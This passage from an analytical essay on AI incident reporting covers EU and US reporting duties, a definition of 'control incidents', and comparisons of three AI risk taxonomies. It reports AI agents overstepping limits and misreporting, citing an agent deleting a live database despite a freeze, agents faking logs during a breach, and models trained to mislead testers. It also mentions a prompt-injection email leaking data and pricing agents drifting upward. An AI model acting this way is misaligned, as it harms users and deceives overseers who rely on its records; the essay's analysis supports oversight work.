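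People lose skills gradually, so there is no clear date on which a 15-day deadline could start. Suppose radiologists rely on an AI system for years and then miss a tumour that it also missed. Once the rules apply, Article 73 could require the system's provider to report the incident if the patient dies. That report would probably describe one misread scan, and the hospital might never examine whether its staff could still read scans unaided.

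Interactions between systems can fall outside all five duties, even when they cause losses. Two pricing agents that drift towards higher prices injure nobody and expose no personal data, and pricing is not a high-risk use. Five lenders that reject the same person might eventually have to report discrimination under Article 73, but each would see only its own decisions.

### A federal definition without a harm condition

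In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa filings, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The demand came from a task force, not from a statute with a defined trigger, deadline and penalty.

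The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent breaches its operator's limits, or undermines human oversight, through significant uninstructed actions. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Hoefer stresses that an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and that the guidance has a separate category for near misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

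This is almost the opposite of the requirement in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, which covers only cases with an adversary. EchoLeak, the crafted email that could make Copilot leak data, belongs in that taxonomy but would not be a control incident, because an attacker wrote the instructions. The Hugging Face breach is clearly a control incident. The visa filings look like one too, and so does the Replit deletion, because the agent broke an explicit freeze. However, the guidance is aimed mainly at training and testing. The pricing agents would still not count if they stayed within the limits their operators set.

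The practices ask companies to preserve evidence, strengthen containment before restarting an agent, and notify the government and affected parties. Companies can ignore them without breaking any rule, so the definition supplies a missing term more than a legal duty. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, covers an earlier workshop with more than 400 participants. According to the report, the agency's plans include updating its guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

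### Proposals for wider duties

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, would make near misses reportable by law. It would also include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would remove the argument over the AI Act's testing exemption. Its other recommendations concern what happens around a report:

- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
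- more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it
- rules on what data developers must preserve
- trials of a "safe harbour", or legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
- plans to fix the failures, with checks that companies carry them out and share the lessons

The Hugging Face inquiry is a good argument for independent investigations. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Their findings about the agents' behaviour were valuable, but a regulator could not use them to judge whether the company had responded properly.

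GovAI concentrates on frontier developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object mainly that the RAISE Act identifies dangerous models by the money and computing power spent on training them. They would instead look at an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it operates. Hundreds of thousands of agent tools were available by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. Under a computing threshold, a small model with access to a company's payment system can fall outside a reporting duty that covers a much larger model that only answers questions.

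Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't see what happens on a stranger's computer, so making the developer responsible for reports achieves little. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that build and deploy agents. They cite a demonstration from June 2026 in which University of Toronto researchers built a computer worm that ran on freely available models and adapted as it spread. The demonstration shows that such a worm is feasible, but it isn't evidence that anyone has released one. Developers' inability to see how their models are used is a stronger argument for wider reporting, because it applies to ordinary accidents as well.

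They also warn that training can reward models for misleading the people who test or investigate them, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. The faked logs in the Hugging Face case suggest that investigators can't assume an agent's own record is accurate.

### The case for high thresholds

A wider duty would also take staff time away from repairing the damage, and one event can trigger several duties at once. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 tries to limit overlapping reports for this reason. Arnold and Llerena reply that state laws currently require little more than a date and a brief summary, which take little work. That answer works less well for GovAI's proposals, since an independent investigation takes far more work than a summary. A legislator could reasonably require brief notices for many events and thorough investigations for a few.

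Officials may also receive more reports than they can read. Suppose an office can examine 50 reports a year. A broad duty brings in 1,000, of which 20 reveal a serious safety failure. If the office picks 50 at random, it will on average find

50 × 20 / 1,000 = 1

of the 20. A narrower duty that produced ten reports, five of them serious, would teach it more. The broad duty becomes useful only if the reports contain enough standard information to put the serious cases near the top, and Matias and Zhang point out that no standards for AI incident reports exist yet. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events and, where speed would get in the way of repairs, a short notice followed by a fuller account.

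Confidentiality is the hardest problem. A candid report explains what failed and when the company knew, which would help other developers but also, as Hoefer notes, a plaintiff or prosecutor. California's complaint uses OpenAI's alleged admission of more than 80 losses of control, which other companies' lawyers have presumably noticed. The Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that this will hold in practice. A report may also describe an unpatched software flaw, so publishing it too early could help attackers.

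Some state laws limit what agencies can share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. Arnold and Llerena object that this information does little good "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They would let agencies pass it to federal officials and warn companies that have the same vulnerability.

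## Would one shared taxonomy close the gaps?

Officials can compare incident reports from different companies only if the companies sort events the same way, and teams within one company have the same problem. Suppose that in a year the security team logs 12 AI events, the privacy team 9 and the reliability team 15. The company may have had as many as 36 events, or as few as 15 if the longest log includes everything in the other two. A single taxonomy would help produce one count, but so would giving each event an ID number that all three teams use, which is much easier to agree on.

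A better argument for a single list is that it avoids duplicate work. Leaks of personal data, for example, appear on almost every list. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, from a company that audits AI systems, matches its category for such leaks to entries in seven frameworks, including the EU AI Act and IBM's risk atlas. An auditor can test a model once and use the result as evidence for all seven, although their legal duties still differ.

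A company could also put one person in charge of each category, so that two teams don't each leave a hazard to the other. But managers would still have to choose that person. In the earlier notation, a shared taxonomy replaces the functions *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ with a single *f*, but it doesn't define *m*, which assigns each hazard to someone.

### Three attempts at a single list

Chang and colleagues published a framework from the networking company Cisco in December 2025. They reviewed ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, OWASP's lists and several AI companies' guidelines, and designed the framework to fill the gaps they saw. It divides 19 objectives, defined as attackers' goals, into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. They also drew up 25 categories of harmful content, such as malware, hate speech and unauthorised medical advice, from existing research, datasets, standards and content filters.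 They don't report testing the framework on real incidents.

The AI System Threat Vector Taxonomy came out a month earlier. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* presents it as a common language for engineers, who talk about attacks on models, and for lawyers and directors, who want to know what an attack could cost. Its author reviewed 47 sources and defined nine domains with 53 sub-threats. Each domain corresponds to certain kinds of business loss, so a manager can estimate the loss in money. As a test, the author sorted 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that all of them fit the taxonomy.

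Eticas built its taxonomy from audits of more than 50 AI systems in twelve sectors. The version of July 2026 has ten categories and 70 subcategories. If auditors need two different methods to test a risk, Eticas splits it, and if they would always test two risks together, it merges them. To demonstrate that a category can lead to a verdict on a real model, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* grades an early version of GPT-4 on leaks of personal data:

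1. A tester puts somebody's email address into the text the model is working with, then tries to make the model reveal it.
2. The model reveals the address in 0% of trials if the prompt contains no example of such a disclosure, 51% if it contains one and 84% if it contains three.
3. The auditor converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5, where 5 is the worst.
4. The worst severity determines the grade, which is E, the lowest.

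The average of the three rates, 45%, would not have shown that the model's protection worked only against someone who made little effort. The thresholds also depend on where the leaked data came from. The model gets the top severity at a disclosure rate of 60% if a user supplied the data, but at 30% if it memorised the data in training, because the user had no idea the data was there.

The rates come from a published benchmark, and Eticas has run this kind of grading on only parts of two areas, privacy and fairness. This is good evidence that a category can guide an audit, but it doesn't cover AI agents and can't show whether the 70 subcategories leave anything out.

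The next table looks for six hazards in each taxonomy. "None" means that no category clearly fits.

| Hazard | Cisco | Threat Vector | Eticas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crafted email makes Copilot leak data | Indirect prompt injection | Misuse | AI-specific attacks |
| A hiring tool wrongly rejects more Black applicants | None | Biases | Disparate impact on protected groups |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | None; the nearest entry describes an attack | Unreliable outputs, at a stretch | Autonomous actions and tool use |
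| Two pricing agents drift to higher prices | None | None | Multi-agent integrity |
| Workers gradually lose their skills | None | None | Autonomy and agency, which Eticas has not yet published |
| A model reproduces a copyrighted novel | Intellectual property infringement | None; its category covers theft of a company's own secrets | None |

Another reader might place some of these entries differently. The selection of hazards also favours Eticas, whose taxonomy is the newest, because several of them come from recent debates about agents. Even so, each of the three taxonomies leaves out at least one hazard that another includes.

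### Full marks from the author

Chang and colleagues compare their framework with four alternatives on seven dimensions: content safety, AI security, coverage of the life cycle, multiple agents and tools, different media, the supply chain, and "unified integration". They give their own framework, Cisco's, a "yes" on all seven. ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists get one "yes" each, and the AI companies' guidelines get none.

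This result was almost inevitable, because four of the framework's five design principles, including attention to the life cycle and to multiple agents, are also dimensions in the comparison. If the comparison had rows for unequal error rates and for harmful actions that nobody prompted, Cisco's framework would probably get a "no" in both, even though Chang and colleagues' definition of AI safety includes behaving fairly.

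Some of the "yes" marks are also generous. Chang and colleagues mention collusion between agents in their summary, but their multi-agent entries cover attacks such as prompt injection and impersonation instead. They planned to publish a separate taxonomy for agents soon afterwards, which may have filled part of this gap.

Nobody has to be dishonest for such a comparison to mislead. Authors who notice a missing hazard will usually add it to their taxonomy. The hazards still missing are mostly ones they didn't think of, so these will be missing from their checklist too. Let *C* be the set of hazards a taxonomy covers and *D* the set on the checklist. The measured coverage is

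|*C* ∩ *D*| / |*D*|,

which equals 100% whenever *D* lies entirely within *C*, however many hazards lie outside both.

Someone else's checklist is a better test of a taxonomy's coverage than its own categories. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* acknowledges that its mapping tables, with one row for each Eticas category, can't reveal a category that Eticas lacks. The company therefore also checked its taxonomy against the twelve risk areas in NIST's profile for generative AI. It found direct coverage for seven, partial coverage for four and a gap for intellectual property. Eticas staff did the checking and had a commercial interest in the result, but they did report a gap. The check would still have missed any hazard absent from both lists.

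### When everything fits

The 133 incidents in the Threat Vector test also came from an outside database, but the author had already used it to help decide which sub-threats mattered most. The perfect score is less impressive because most of the incidents fell into two domains, misuse (81) and unreliable outputs (36). Another seven fell under the supply chain, and the remaining six domains had nine in total.

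A standard way to measure such concentration is the effective number of categories,

1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₉²),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of incidents in domain *i*. Nine equally full domains would give 9. The actual figure is about 2.2, so for these incidents the nine domains separated cases only about as well as two equally full ones.

A score of 100% mainly shows that the domains are broad. Misuse, for example, includes deepfakes, prompt injection and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. These might be handled by a fraud investigator, a security engineer and a personnel manager, none of whom would learn much from the label. The sub-threats separate these cases, but *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* gives no counts at that level. It also doesn't mention a second person checking the labels, and it contradicts itself about which failures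 are most common, giving unreliable outputs and biases in the methods section but misuse in the results. Some of the concentration must come from the database, which contains many cases of fraud.

Adding categories makes a list more precise but harder to use. Eticas auditors typically examine ten to thirty subcategories per system, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* argues that a scheme with 314 types of risk takes too much effort to apply. A list detailed enough to guide every profession's work would probably be even longer.

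People also need different lists because they ask different questions. Developers list risks by stage and regulators list them by harm, while China's AI safety framework groups them by source and the OECD's principles start from values that governments can agree on. A developer might classify a biased hiring tool under "training data", while a regulator might classify it under "unequal outcomes". Both would be correct, and merging the two categories would make the list less useful to both.

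Eticas concludes that the field needs several frameworks rather than one. Its own taxonomy would also be hard to adopt as a common language because the company has published only 32 of the 70 subcategories. Cisco's list is public, but its codes aren't fully consistent. Chang and colleagues use OB-002 for data theft in the text, but it stands for jailbreaks in the full list. Somebody would have to correct such errors in a shared taxonomy and publish changes that thousands of companies could follow.

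### What happens to the leftovers

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) describe an ideal classification as one that follows consistent principles, has categories that do not overlap and leaves nothing out. They studied working classifications of diseases, race and nursing tasks, among others, and found none that met these conditions. The International Classification of Diseases had been revised about every ten years since the 1890s and still mixed at least four principles. Even with this shared classification, the figures were not all comparable, because people often used it to record what their culture expected, such as low rates of heart attack in Japan.

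But the disease classification has been useful to doctors, statisticians and governments for over a century. Bowker and Star explain this kind of success with the term "boundary object", meaning something several communities share in a loose form and each adapts more strictly to its own work. For AI incidents, the shared part could be a short record of the event's number, the system, what happened and who was harmed. Security, privacy and fairness teams could then add their own categories without agreeing on each other's.

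Every version of such a system will have leftovers that fit none of its named categories. Bowker and Star urge designers to keep examining what "other" categories obscure, and Star (2010) gives an example in *Residual Categories* of what can happen when they don't. Early in the AIDS epidemic, doctors associated the disease mainly with gay men, and cases among health workers and blood transfusion recipients remained puzzling leftovers for several years.

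Cases without their own category can be rare and still matter a great deal. The occupational classification shared by Australia and New Zealand gives a job its own category only if enough people do it, which, as Star points out, puts the prime minister under "not elsewhere classified". Likewise, an AI company that waited for ten similar events before creating a category would file the first nine deleted databases under "other".

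### Two fields with problems in common

A shared list might at least get specialists from different fields to work together. Research on AI ethics and AI safety suggests that a common vocabulary would not be enough. In their study of 3,555 papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which a paper can treat the other field:

| Mode | What the researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Leave the other field's arguments aside | 95.4% of the total |
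| Compartmentalised coexistence | Put the other field's concerns beside their own without really connecting them | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Work on a shared problem and address the disagreements | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Reject the other field's framing | 32 |

About 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers refer to the other field. Roughly 85% of these papers still count as disengaged because they mention the other field's concerns but do little to address them.

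Ethics and safety researchers both study opaque models, weak governance, unreliable benchmarks, poorly documented training data, models that fail on unfamiliar data, and misuse, but they approach these problems differently. When a model is opaque, ethics researchers tend to ask whether a rejected applicant gets an explanation she can act on, while safety researchers look inside the model for ways to monitor and control it. A single category called "lack of transparency" would include both kinds of work without bringing them closer together. Interactions between systems get even less joint attention. Of the 163 papers that engage with the other field or combine its concerns with their own, only six discuss whether a group of individually safe systems is safe.

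A language model scored the papers, so the exact shares are uncertain. The researchers checked all 172 papers that the model first placed in the three rarer modes, but only 100 of the rest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they initially agreed with the model at 0.48 on engagement and 0.38 on integration. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are less independent. If 2% of the papers the model called disengaged were misclassified, the 163 would grow by about 70, but the large majority of papers would still be disengaged.

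Co-authorship records support the same conclusion. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within one field to 90.7%. But the study assigned papers to fields by keyword, and by that measure about half of the researchers with two or more papers had worked on both safety and ethics, so individual researchers are less divided than the 83.1% figure suggests.

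Neither study shows that anyone missed a hazard. A fairness specialist and a safety specialist at the same company may never have cited each other but talk every day. Still, the separation makes missed hazards more plausible, especially where one field's safeguard causes a problem for the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups. A safety team could record the drop in toxic language as a success, and the fairness team might not learn of the added bias until the product was on sale.

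### Remedies that keep the lists separate

Companies can deal with many of these problems without merging their lists. The table compares five ways of doing so.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several labels per event | Events that are split between professions | Adding up the labels counts some events twice |
| A named owner for cases with no category | Hazards that no list names or no team handles | The owner needs time and authority |
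| Regular review of "other" cases | Hazards hidden in a catch-all | It covers only what somebody has recorded |
| Shared scenario exercises | Split hazards, including some that have not yet caused an incident | People explore only what they can imagine |
| System-level hazard analysis | Hazards that arise between systems or between people and systems | It may need information that other companies keep to themselves |

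Double counting is easy to avoid if each event has its own ID. Suppose 30 events in a company's log have a security label, 25 have a privacy label and 10 have both. Then 30 + 25 − 10 = 45 events, not 55, have at least one of these labels. Several labels per entry would also have helped the MIT repository and its incident tracker, which allow only one subdomain for each.

A named owner can be one person who receives every case the teams can't place and has a week to assign it. The Basel rules for banks similarly specify which category takes a loss that could belong to two. For the chatbot that repeats a stranger's phone number, the owner would have to work for either the supplier or the company running it, so the two would need to agree which in their contract.

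Reviewing leftover cases has revealed missing categories before, both for the MIT repository and for the study of AI agents at work. Companies could examine similar cases in their own logs. It would help to record why "other" was chosen, because a case with too little information requires asking for more details rather than adding a category, as a case that fits nowhere would. Star lists "none of the above", "not stated" and "don't know" among the labels that large surveys already use for this.

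In a scenario exercise, people from several teams work through the same invented event. They might take an agent whose practice website fails to load and ask who would notice, who could stop the agent and whose rules it would break. The exercise can also help them find conflicting safeguards before an incident, such as when a privacy engineer wants to delete logs quickly and a security engineer wants to keep them for a year.

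The best reason for optimism about system-level hazard analysis comes from tests of several systems together, such as the simulations in which two driving models with incompatible rules blocked an ambulance. An analyst who included both models and the ambulance in an STPA diagram should think to ask what happens if the models' rules differ, before anyone runs a simulation.

These examples are evidence that such methods can find hazards or missing categories, but they don't measure whether fewer people came to harm. The papers on the three unified taxonomies don't measure this either, and they don't report that companies found more hazards after adopting the taxonomies.

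A company with many product teams could test whether joint exercises and monthly reviews of each team's "other" cases reduce harm. It could randomly assign half the teams to do both, let the rest carry on as usual, and compare the two groups after a year. The comparison would have to use harm per thousand hours of use rather than the number of hazards reported, because a team that looks harder will report more hazards even if its products are no more dangerous.
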